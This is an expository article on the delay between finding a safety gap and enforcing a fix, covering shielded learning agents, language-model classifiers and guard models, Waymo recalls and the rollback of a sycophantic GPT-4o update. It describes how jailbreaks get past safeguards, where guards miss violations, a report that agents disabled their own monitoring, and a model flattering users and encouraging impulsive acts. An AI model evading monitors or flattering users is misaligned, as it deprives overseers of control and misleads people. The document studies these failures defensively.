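To combine two rules with "and", the software merges their automata. The merged automaton can have up to three times the product of their state counts, so two automata with 20 states each can produce one with 1,200. The robot may have to pause while the software processes a large change. If the robot cannot carry out a change, the software notifies the user and suggests alternatives.

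### Shields recomputed on a schedule

A shield relies on a model of its environment, and that model can go out of date even if the rules stay the same. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, recompute their shields at fixed intervals, and each shield stays in force until the next one replaces it. Their shields override traffic lights to keep the queues on different roads balanced. The software estimates how likely each change in the queues is, giving more weight to recent observations, and computes the next shield from these estimates.

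In one simulation, traffic shifted towards one road after 500 seconds, but the first shield update came at 1,000 seconds. Computing a shield for queues of up to 15 cars took less than a second, so the update schedule caused almost all of the delay. The team proposes a statistical test to skip updates when traffic has not changed, and the same test could trigger an update early. The shields eventually cut waiting times by orders of magnitude, though some needed several updates first.

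The computation is fast because it treats the traffic-light controller as random, with probabilities estimated from its past behaviour. For queues of up to nine cars, it took 0.16 seconds, compared with 632 seconds for an earlier method that allowed for the worst possible controller. The guarantee is weaker in return. If the estimates are right, the shield minimises a long-run average penalty for unequal queues and for its own interventions, but it does not rule out any particular bad event.

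*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that enforces a safety rule on a learning agent and is updated on a schedule. The shield allows an action if the estimated model gives the agent at least a 95 per cent chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows those that are nearly as safe as the safest one. The method assumes that the environment does not change and that the designer knows which outcomes are possible, though not how likely they are. Each shield stays in force until the next update, but in 5 per cent of steps the agent explores by taking a random action that the shield does not check.

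Updating the shield more often did not reliably make the agent safer. In an aircraft simulation, updating it every 250 training runs instead of every 2,000 raised the final risk of an unsafe run from 7.0 to 12.9 per cent. In a task where the agent had to pass close to a gravity well, the same change lowered the risk from 8.2 per cent to zero. Updates temporarily reduced the agent's reward in three of the five test environments, because the agent had learned to act under the previous shield.

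### Repairing a specification after an assumption fails

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for recomputing a shield when events contradict one of its assumptions. In the main example, a mine pump must switch on after high water and switch off after methane, because pumping then could cause an explosion. The designer assumed that high water and methane would never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules and the shield's guarantee no longer applies.

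When a checker detects the broken assumption, the system pauses the agent and starts the repair software. The software first weakens the assumption to fit what has happened. If no controller could then satisfy the rules, it also weakens them as little as possible and synthesises a new shield. For the mine, the repaired rule is to switch the pump on after high water only if there is no methane.

The team proves that the repaired specification fits the observed events, that some controller can satisfy it, and that the new shield can take over from the current state. The guarantee holds only if the environment obeys the repaired assumptions and pausing for the repair is harmless. A simulation can be paused, but the water in a real mine would keep rising during the repair.

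The proof does not show that the repaired rules are acceptable. They allow the mine to flood for as long as the methane remains, and its operators might want to evacuate it instead. In tests where the assumption failed, the repaired shield succeeded 100 per cent of the time, and a fixed shield that was meant to enforce both original rules succeeded 0 per cent of the time. But success meant obeying the repaired rules, so the result does not show that the pump prevented flooding.

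The team also tested the method on the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. Once the submarine was down to 48 of its 64 units of oxygen, it began to use oxygen twice as fast. The repair kept the rule against running out of oxygen but dropped the requirement to rescue divers at some depths.

When the change came, the submarine had 48 units of oxygen left, enough to surface from any depth. It rises 4 units of depth per step, so surfacing from the maximum depth of 92 takes 23 steps and uses 46 units of oxygen at the faster rate. If the change had come with 40 units left, a submarine at maximum depth would have run out of oxygen 12 units below the surface. The repair software would then have had to weaken the oxygen rule to produce a workable specification.

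Some assumptions can fail without triggering a repair. For example, no finite wait can disprove the assumption that methane always clears eventually, so the team suggests issuing a warning after a long wait. The repair also never makes the rules stricter, so it cannot enforce a correction that forbids something new. Someone has to write the new rule and decide how the system should switch to it.

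## Updating the safeguards of language models

Writing a new rule for a language model may take only a minute, because the rule can be an ordinary sentence. Making a deployed model follow it takes longer, and nobody can yet prove that the model always will. Developers may need to correct a model after a report of harm that no rule covered, or after the discovery of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards. They can respond in four main ways.

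| Change | Time to take effect | Reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the instructions placed before each conversation | Minutes | Products that use those instructions | The model may ignore the new instruction or apply it too widely |
| Edit a written policy that a separate model applies to each exchange | Minutes, plus testing | All traffic sent to that model | Delay and computing cost at every check |
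| Retrain a classifier that screens prompts and replies | Hours to days | All traffic the classifier screens | New errors on topics it used to handle well |
| Train the main model further | Usually days or more | Every product that uses the new version | Changes in unrelated behaviour |

Editing the main model's instructions and training it further both rely on that model to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, measured how much protection separate classifiers add. They paid people to attack a protected model. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers about 16 per cent of the time, and a model with safety training did so about 14 per cent of the time. A classifier for prompts cut the rate to 2 per cent, and adding a second classifier for replies cut it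 to 0.5 per cent. The safety training was general, so training aimed at these particular attacks might have achieved more.

### Retraining a classifier from a few examples

An early experiment suggested that developers could patch a safeguard after seeing very few successful attacks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that a developer had seen one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak. They had a language model make 1,000 attempts per type at writing variations on the example, then retrained a classifier on the variations and on harmless prompts. The success rate of the six types fell more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions absent from the training data fell more than 15-fold. Refusals of harmless prompts rose slightly.

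Much of the improvement came from the variations. After retraining without them, attacks still succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 1.3 per cent with them. The team also tried adding a protective text to each user's prompt. Without variations, this worked better than retraining, but adding variations hardly improved it. A developer could therefore add a protective text first and replace it with a retrained classifier later.

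Peng and colleagues add that rapid response works only if the developer finds jailbreaks quickly and no single failure does great harm. In the terms used for robots, rapid response can at best bound the violation, because some attacks succeed before the update.

Sharma and colleagues' classifiers learn from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. To add a rule, the developer edits the list, has a language model generate new examples and retrains the classifiers. The team demonstrated the method with a constitution about chemical weapons. The protected model refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts unlike those in training, compared with 14 per cent without classifiers. The refusal rate for real users' traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7 per cent. Language models that were only prompted to act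 as classifiers blocked fewer attacks, refused more ordinary traffic and required more computation.

About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier, extremely cautious prototype, and none of their reports contained detailed answers to all ten test questions. But that caution also led the prototype to refuse about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, a rate too high for most products even for a day.

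*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the computation needed for this kind of protection. The production version begins with a probe, a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations, which takes almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and a combined score determines whether the exchange is blocked. The table compares four designs. In it, a serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

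| Design | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that checks prompt and reply together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier (production version) | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

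The reduction in computing is large, but the evidence that the production version is harder to attack is weak. At the vulnerability rate of the design with two classifiers, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average. The chance of finding no more than one would be 48 per cent, and even at the previous generation's rate it would be 12 per cent.

The 0.050 per cent refusal rate comes from a month of "shadow" operation, in which the safeguard assessed real traffic without blocking anything. Sha and colleagues' factory software went through a similar stage. Shadow operation measures false refusals well, but a developer who knows the current safeguard has a hole can't wait a month to close it.

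### A retraining pipeline in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) measures how long a system takes to retrain a small classifier sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs some of the researchers. People spend about 2 hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then take about 5 hours to generate training data and 3 to check it, and training takes another 6. A round therefore takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs further correction. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours.

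Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language for which it generated poor training data, and people took over. Response times count from when someone notices the threat, so they leave out the period when the classifier was failing unobserved.

During the 16 to 24 hours before the update, the old classifier remains in use, and it may miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones. When requests for help with gambling became a concern, it detected only 43 per cent of the harmful ones. On one new type of jailbreak, it detected 97 per cent of harmful prompts but also flagged 67 per cent of harmless ones. Waiting a day for the update was therefore mainly a safety risk in the gambling case and mainly an inconvenience to users in the jailbreak case. After retraining, the classifier detected at least 97 per cent of harmful prompts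 in both cases and flagged less than 2 per cent of harmless ones.

Fully automatic systems also need a way to detect the threat. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that retrains when it receives prompts unlike its training data. It blocked all the tested attacks after a median of two updates. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on two new kinds of misinformation, its detector for unfamiliar prompts never triggered, because the requests looked like ordinary text. The classifier therefore did not retrain, and the gap stayed open.

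### Policies that take effect without retraining

A developer can avoid retraining by using a model that takes the policy as part of its input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which anyone can download. Each reasons about how a written policy applies to a piece of text and gives a verdict. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and can change its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier.

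When OpenAI launches a new model, it often begins with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks. This resembles treating unseen space as an obstacle, since most later updates loosen the rules. In some recent launches, the reasoning for safety checks used as much as 16 per cent of all computing.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model got credit for a text only if it judged the text correctly under every one of several policies. The two models scored 46.3 and 43.6 per cent, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 per cent. This all-or-nothing score does not separate missed harms from false alarms. OpenAI also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. To save time, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content to examine, and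 it sometimes runs the slower check after the user has begun to receive the reply. The user may then see part of a forbidden answer before the system intervenes.

The wording of a policy greatly affects how accurately a model applies it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a model that checks whether prompts to a coding assistant contain confidential data. The model classified 64.6 per cent of prompts correctly with a one-line rule and 96.8 per cent with a full written policy. With the full policy, it had 3.0 per cent false positives and a median delay of 669 milliseconds.

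Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found a similar effect in a gate that checks every action a coding agent proposes. An agent here is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task. Given a one-sentence definition of each of 23 rules, one leading model detected 89.3 per cent of violations but interrupted 30.6 per cent of harmless actions. When Beno added examples of what each rule did and did not cover, detection rose to 98.2 per cent and interruptions fell to 4.8 per cent. With the examples, 1,000 checks cost $0.46. The test used synthetic data without attackers, and Beno's company sells such a gate.

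A correction is often a single sentence, the form that works worst in both studies. The gap therefore includes the time it takes to write examples, even though the guard needs no training. More rules also mean more false alarms, because each rule gives the guard another chance to stop a harmless action. A long policy can still be useful. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports 88.4 per cent accuracy on policies with 51 to 100 rules.

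### Checking that an edit changed the verdicts

Saving a new policy does not ensure that a guard model follows it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took texts that broke a rule and deleted that rule, which made the texts acceptable. A guard built to apply written policies changed its verdict in only 36 per cent of cases. A smaller general-purpose model did so in 64 per cent, or 82 per cent when it reasoned before answering. Changing the order of the rules, which should have no effect, reduced the specialised guard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. Guards that reason do better, but they were more than ten times slower in these tests.

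Deleting a rule loosens the safeguard, so a guard that keeps enforcing the deleted rule only refuses too much. But the result suggests that such a guard relies partly on what it learned in training, so it may also fail to enforce new rules.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, tested a guard on 30 cases whose correct verdict changed when they edited a rule and 30 whose correct verdict did not. The guard judges whether each case is compliant and, separately, whether it is safe. Its compliance verdict was right for all 30 unchanged cases but only 21 of the changed ones. When a limit on storing data fell from 90 days to 30, the guard still judged all six cases that had become violations to be compliant. Its safety verdict was right for all 30 changed cases but wrongly marked six of the unchanged ones as unsafe. Testing only the cases that should change would have missed those six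 errors.

In the same system, editing a rule changes the warnings people receive but not which actions the agent can take. Hu and colleagues keep the guard's diagnosis separate from the gate that permits or blocks an agent's actions, because an agent may have a good reason to handle harmful material, such as saving a fraudulent email for an investigation. The gate does not use the rules behind the diagnosis, so the agent can still do what an edited rule forbids.

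### Safe sets without a state space

To compute a safe set for a language model, as engineers do for a robot, a developer would need to define the model's state. The obvious candidate is the conversation so far. The model's weights determine how likely each next word is, so in one sense its dynamics are known exactly. But the weights don't determine what the user will write next, or what people and software will do with the reply, and researchers have no agreed state that covers all of this. There are also far too many possible conversations to represent on a grid. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, or tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of just ten tokens.

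The failure set is even harder to define. It is clear whether a robot has touched a wall, but whether an explanation of a chemical reaction is harmful may depend on how detailed it is and what the reader already knows. People can write a policy and label examples, and the classifier generalises from those labels.

Like the value function h, the score from Sharma and colleagues' classifier for replies concerns what will happen later as well as what has already happened. After each token, the classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate is too high. But a solver calculates h for the worst case, while the classifier learns to make its estimate from training examples, and there is no proof that a reply with a low score is safe.

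A chatbot is easier to safeguard than a robot in one respect, because it can always stop writing without breaking a rule about forbidden text. No more text should get through once a classifier flags a reply, but a fault in Sharma and colleagues' test system once let through up to 128 more tokens. A chatbot also can't take back text it has already sent, so a new rule may come too late for a conversation in progress.

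Developers can also combine safeguards more simply in a chatbot than in a robot. A robot may hit one obstacle while avoiding another, but a chatbot can always stop writing, which satisfies every rule against harmful text at once.

A new constraint never enlarges a robot's safe set, but retraining a classifier may make it allow things it used to block. To limit this, Ming and colleagues accept a new version if its F1 score, which penalizes both missed harms and false alarms, falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. On one general benchmark, the score fell from 93.7 to 91.1 over the first two updates and had risen to 94.7 by the sixth.

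To avoid such losses, a developer could run the old and new classifiers together and block whatever either one flags. Everything the old classifier would have blocked is still blocked, which corresponds to the guarantee of keeping the old constraint. Running both takes more computing and causes more false refusals. If each classifier refuses 0.05 per cent of traffic, the pair refuses at most 0.10 per cent.

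### Refusal, disabled features and earlier versions

In a Simplex design for a language model, the main model would be the advanced controller, and the guard would be the decision module. The baseline controller could be a refusal, a product with one feature turned off, or an earlier version of the model.

Refusal is the closest equivalent of braking to a stop. It is simple and satisfies any rule that only forbids content, but it can do harm when someone needs the answer. If a parent asks what to do after a child swallows cleaning fluid, a refusal may delay help, so the fallback should at least give the number of a poison centre or emergency service. That message is short enough for people to check in advance, which makes it a better baseline than a blank refusal.

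Turning off a feature affects fewer requests. If a jailbreak works only through uploaded images, the developer can stop accepting images and still accept text. But a blind user may depend on image descriptions to read a medicine label, and another company's software may fail if the feature disappears without warning.

Reverting to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, keeps the whole product running. The earlier version has a record of use but no proof of safety, like the 747's control laws. Reverting also brings back every weakness the developer has fixed since, and attackers may remember them. Ming and colleagues make reverting easy by training each classifier from the same original model, so they can discard a bad version without losing anything the next one needs.

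The switching test is also weaker, because a guard sometimes accepts an action it should have blocked. Among the seven best models in Beno's test, between 0.5 and 1.3 per cent of hazardous actions triggered no rule. If a guard misses 1 per cent of hazardous actions and its errors are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of 50 such actions gets through.

### Agents halfway through a task

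An agent can do damage faster than anyone can correct it. Beno cites a report of a coding agent that destroyed a live storage volume and every backup in nine seconds. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which describes a guard retrained over ten rounds, makes the related point about measurement that blocking an agent later does not undo an attack that has already succeeded.

Stopping can also leave things worse than either finishing or never starting. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database. It has copied half of them and pointed the website at the new database when an operator forbids it to write any more data. If the agent stops at once, it obeys the new rule, but half the customers can't log in.

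The designer can prevent this by choosing the order of the steps. If the agent copies all the records first and redirects the website last, it can stop at any point before the last step without harming customers. For steps that must leave something temporarily broken, the agent could store a plan for undoing them, as Black-Box Simplex stores a checked sequence of commands. The guard would then allow a step only if that plan still worked afterwards. A correction can invalidate the plan, as with the robot whose loading bay closed. For example, a ban on all writing forbids the agent from restoring the old settings, so an operator who issues one should say whether repairs are exempt.

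Strict guards interrupt more legitimate work. Hu and colleagues compared their gate with a larger language model that judged each action. An agent completed 51 of 64 ordinary tasks with the gate and 57 with the larger model. That difference could be due to chance, but the gate blocked 25 proposed actions, while the larger model blocked only three. The gate was faster, however, taking 1.3 seconds to check actions per task instead of 4.8.

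Simplex also depends on what Sha calls protection, meaning that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the verified part. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, agents weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. A designer can protect the guard's software by running it on a separate machine and withholding any password that would let the agent change the guard's settings. But the guard still has to process text that the agent or an attacker wrote, which may mislead it.

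Cunningham and colleagues' probe is less separate from the model it protects, because it takes its input from inside that model. Simplex needs no new proof when its advanced controller is replaced, but updating the main model changes the probe's input, so the probe must be tested again and perhaps retrained.

### What a clean test result proves

Without a verified safe set, developers can still make statistical claims about how often a safeguard fails. If it fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.049. A team that sees no failures in 300 representative tests can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent. The upper bound after n tests without a failure is about 3/n, so showing at the same confidence that a safeguard fails no more than once in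 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

Hu and colleagues found no policy violations by a guarded agent in the 48 attack tasks they could check, but so small a test supports only a weak claim, since the 95 per cent interval for the violation rate extends to 7.41 per cent. The agent had no violations without a guard either, so the result does not show that the guard helped.

The calculation also assumes that the team chose the number of tests in advance, but developers in a hurry to close a gap have an obvious reason to keep testing until a batch passes. Suppose a safeguard fails 1 per cent of the time, and the team runs up to three batches of 300 tests, stopping at the first with no failures. The chance of getting such a batch is 14 per cent, almost three times the stated 5 per cent.

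A sequential test remains valid whenever the team stops. It can work like this:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply the score by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, after each pass.
3. Multiply it by 0.2 after each failure.
4. Conclude that the failure rate is below 1 per cent if the score ever reaches 20.

If the true failure rate is exactly 1 per cent, the score stays level on average, because 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1. At higher failure rates, it tends to fall. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks it.

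The sequential test needs 373 passes if nothing fails, and about 200 more for each failure. A fixed test needs only 299 passes, but it allows no failures. The sequential test suits the gap because the team can install the safeguard as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If the team retrains the safeguard in the meantime, the score must restart at 1, because the earlier passes came from a different classifier.

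### Attackers and the sampling assumption

Both kinds of test require cases that represent the inputs the safeguard will receive in use. A random sample of recent traffic may be good enough for ordinary mistakes. But attackers choose prompts they expect to get past the safeguard, so no sample of past traffic represents those prompts.

If one prompt in 100,000 gets past a safeguard, a test of 300 random prompts will almost certainly find no failures. But an attacker who discovers one of the prompts that work can reuse it and post it online, and the safeguard may then fail close to 100 per cent of the time for everyone who copies it. The test result was correct for the traffic it sampled, but the traffic has changed. Updating the safeguard changes the traffic again, because attackers drop methods that no longer work and look for others.

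The attempts in a paid attack programme aren't independent. One person may make thousands of small changes to the same idea, so 198,000 attempts contain far less information than 198,000 random cases. The participants also don't represent all attackers. No participant found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from a model protected by Cunningham and colleagues' two-classifier design, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

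Such programmes are better at measuring how much effort an attacker needs. The one serious vulnerability in the production version took 30 hours to find, which is longer than Sangfor needs to retrain its classifier. But many attackers can search at once, and the developer starts work only after someone notices that one of them has succeeded.

### Limiting errors over the long run

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021, adaptive conformal inference, that does not assume representative cases. It adjusts a system after every prediction so that its average error rate approaches a target α. Applied to a safeguard, an error would be a harmful reply that gets through. At step t, the safeguard uses a setting αₜ, roughly the share of harmful replies it is prepared to miss. It then updates the setting by the rule

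αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. An error makes the safeguard stricter, and each step without one makes it slightly more lenient. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the average error rate differs from α by exactly |α₁ − αₜ₊₁|/(γT), with the last setting taken at t = T. In the standard method, the setting can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, so the difference is at most

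(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With a step size of 0.05 and a starting level of 0.1, the average error rate can exceed its target by at most 0.19 over the first 100 exchanges and 0.019 over the first 1,000. If the target is also 0.1, the bound allows an error rate of up to 29 per cent over the first 100 exchanges, and any error rate over the first 21. The guarantee holds even if attackers choose every prompt, but it is weak early in the gap.

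A safeguard that can refuse every reply has a tighter limit on missed harms. Once αₜ falls to zero or below, the safeguard blocks every reply, so no more errors can occur until αₜ rises above zero again. With the same numbers, at most 12 harmful replies can get through in the first 100 exchanges. However, harmful replies can get through in all of the first three exchanges, and the safeguard then blocks every reply for the next eight.

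The method also requires every error to be detected. If nobody notices that a reply was harmful, the rule counts it as a success and makes the safeguard more lenient. A 10 per cent error rate would also be far too high for instructions on making a weapon. If the developer instead sets both the target and the starting level to 0.1 per cent and keeps the step size at 0.05, a single detected error makes the safeguard block the next 980 exchanges, including harmless ones.

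## How long the gap has lasted in deployed systems

The solvers described so far take from milliseconds to a few hours, and Sangfor's pipeline retrains a classifier in about a day. In deployed systems, computation may be a small part of the gap. Someone also has to notice the failure, work out which constraint is wrong, decide whether to restrict the system in the meantime, and check that the fix works. Public records of three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how long this can take.

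### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to do this, but also to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus, determined that they were in the way and drove on.

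| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known failure that Waymo attributes to the release |
| 17 October | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
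| 20 November | The Austin school district in Texas reports 19 violations and demands a pause in service |
| 1 December | A Waymo car passes another Austin school bus |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Further violations in Austin |
| November 2026 | NHTSA begins to review whether the fix was adequate |

The rollout ended 56 days after the first known failure. Waymo spent the first 38 days finding the cause, writing a software change and deciding to release it early. Validation took another 6 days, and installation took 12. The recall came 23 days after the last car received the fix, so a recall's date can be a poor guide to when a gap ended.

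Austin ISD complained in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November, three days before Waymo finished the rollout, so the cars involved in those five violations may still have had the old software. Installing an update in stages limits the damage if the update is faulty, but leaves some cars unprotected for longer.

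The later violations are stronger evidence against the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one that had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the car's priorities could not have prevented this violation, because the car had already reached a safe state before a person's mistake took it out of that state.

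Austin's total had reached 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The rate had fallen from about 1.5 violations per week to about 0.6, but the later period included school holidays. If the holidays took up three weeks, the term-time rate was about 0.9 per week. If the fix had made no difference, a fall at least that large would still happen by chance about 18 per cent of the time.

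A better comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters and whether the company had restricted its service after any incident.

NHTSA's new review covers 2,895 vehicles. The regulator found that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so this doesn't show that the cars became more dangerous. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging but doesn't rule out violations, since the failure on 22 September, for example, led to no citation.

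Waymo kept driving in the interim, although Austin's school district had asked it to stop from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district's police chief said that Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). The district was still asking Waymo to stop in January. A ban on driving near schools would have solved only part of the problem, because buses pick up children throughout the city.

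Waymo argued that no collisions had resulted and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. In terms of the four grades of guarantee, this offers only the old constraint, because the cars would still avoid collisions but might not stay stopped for a bus. Keeping full service for Waymo's passengers put the risk on children getting on and off buses.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo also said the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. That could be true even if the cars still broke the law. In the January incident, five other vehicles also passed the bus. But driving better than the average human does not guarantee that a car will obey the rule.

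### Robotaxis in freeway construction zones

Waymo chose a much stricter interim policy when its cars began driving into freeway construction zones. The dates up to June come mainly from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions |
| From 20 April | Waymo's safety committee reviews the events and restricts freeway driving |
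| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo suspends all freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return cars to freeways |
| 11 November | California's ban on Waymo freeway driving takes effect after new incidents |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall over closed freeway lanes |

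The first restriction applied only to Phoenix, according to American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). It therefore could not prevent the May incidents in California. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs, whereas in the Bay Area they drove between cones, either because they failed to recognise the construction zone or because they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Restricting only Phoenix was reasonable if the fault was confined to that city, but Waymo did not yet know how far the problem extended.

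On 19 May, Waymo suspended freeway driving across its whole fleet. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a freeway construction zone, so the suspension achieved the strongest grade, no violation, for as long as it lasted. Waymo could do this before finishing its software because the suspension removed every situation in which the missing constraint applied. The aviation rule for conditions without a suitable recovery function works in the same way.

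Under the policy, passengers lost access to faster routes, but the rest of the service continued. Waymo began returning cars to freeways after 37 days. On 30 July, Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported that freeway service had resumed in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and described the pause as lasting two months.

The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operating procedures to identify planned closures and give remote assistants more ways to help. But in November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Another appeared to try to get round a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic. California's Department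 of Motor Vehicles then barred the company from the state's freeways until it showed that it had fixed the problem.

The ban came about four and a half months after the return to freeways began. The guarantee of no violation had ended with the restriction, and the replacement software did not provide the same protection. Waymo has since suspended freeway driving across the country, so the closed-lane problem is again being handled by an interim restriction. On 20 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the latest fault, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), and it reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

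On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit but slowed down instead of stopping. Waymo says in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on the same day, it restricted driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This restriction was hard to define precisely because it depended on predicting where floods would occur. A car that met an unexpected flood could still make the same mistake, so the restriction reduced the risk of a violation but did not guarantee that none would occur.

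### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025).

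OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the prompt placed before each conversation, which it said reduced much of the harm. On Monday, it began returning users to the previous version of the model. That took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

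OpenAI used the prompt change as an interim policy and the rollback as the fix. Neither required new training, so OpenAI could act before working out exactly what had gone wrong. It later suggested that several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

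Before the release, a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch checks, and it decided to go ahead.

The earlier version was familiar but came with no guarantee against flattery, and the launch checks did not measure how often it flattered users. The rollback also gave up the improvements OpenAI had intended the update to provide.

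The result was closest to a bounded violation. Once OpenAI decided to act, it could limit further use of the faulty version to about a day, but not what the model told people during that time. There was no measured bound on the sycophancy that remained after the prompt change, and the rollback could not undo any decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

Waymo also traced its school-bus fault to a single release, but returning to the previous software might not have made the cars safe. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports violations from the first week of classes in August, before the faulty release had reached most of the fleet. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). These dates suggest that the cars also failed at school buses for other reasons. The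 recall for the freeway fault covered software going back to March 2022, so Waymo had no obvious earlier version to return to.

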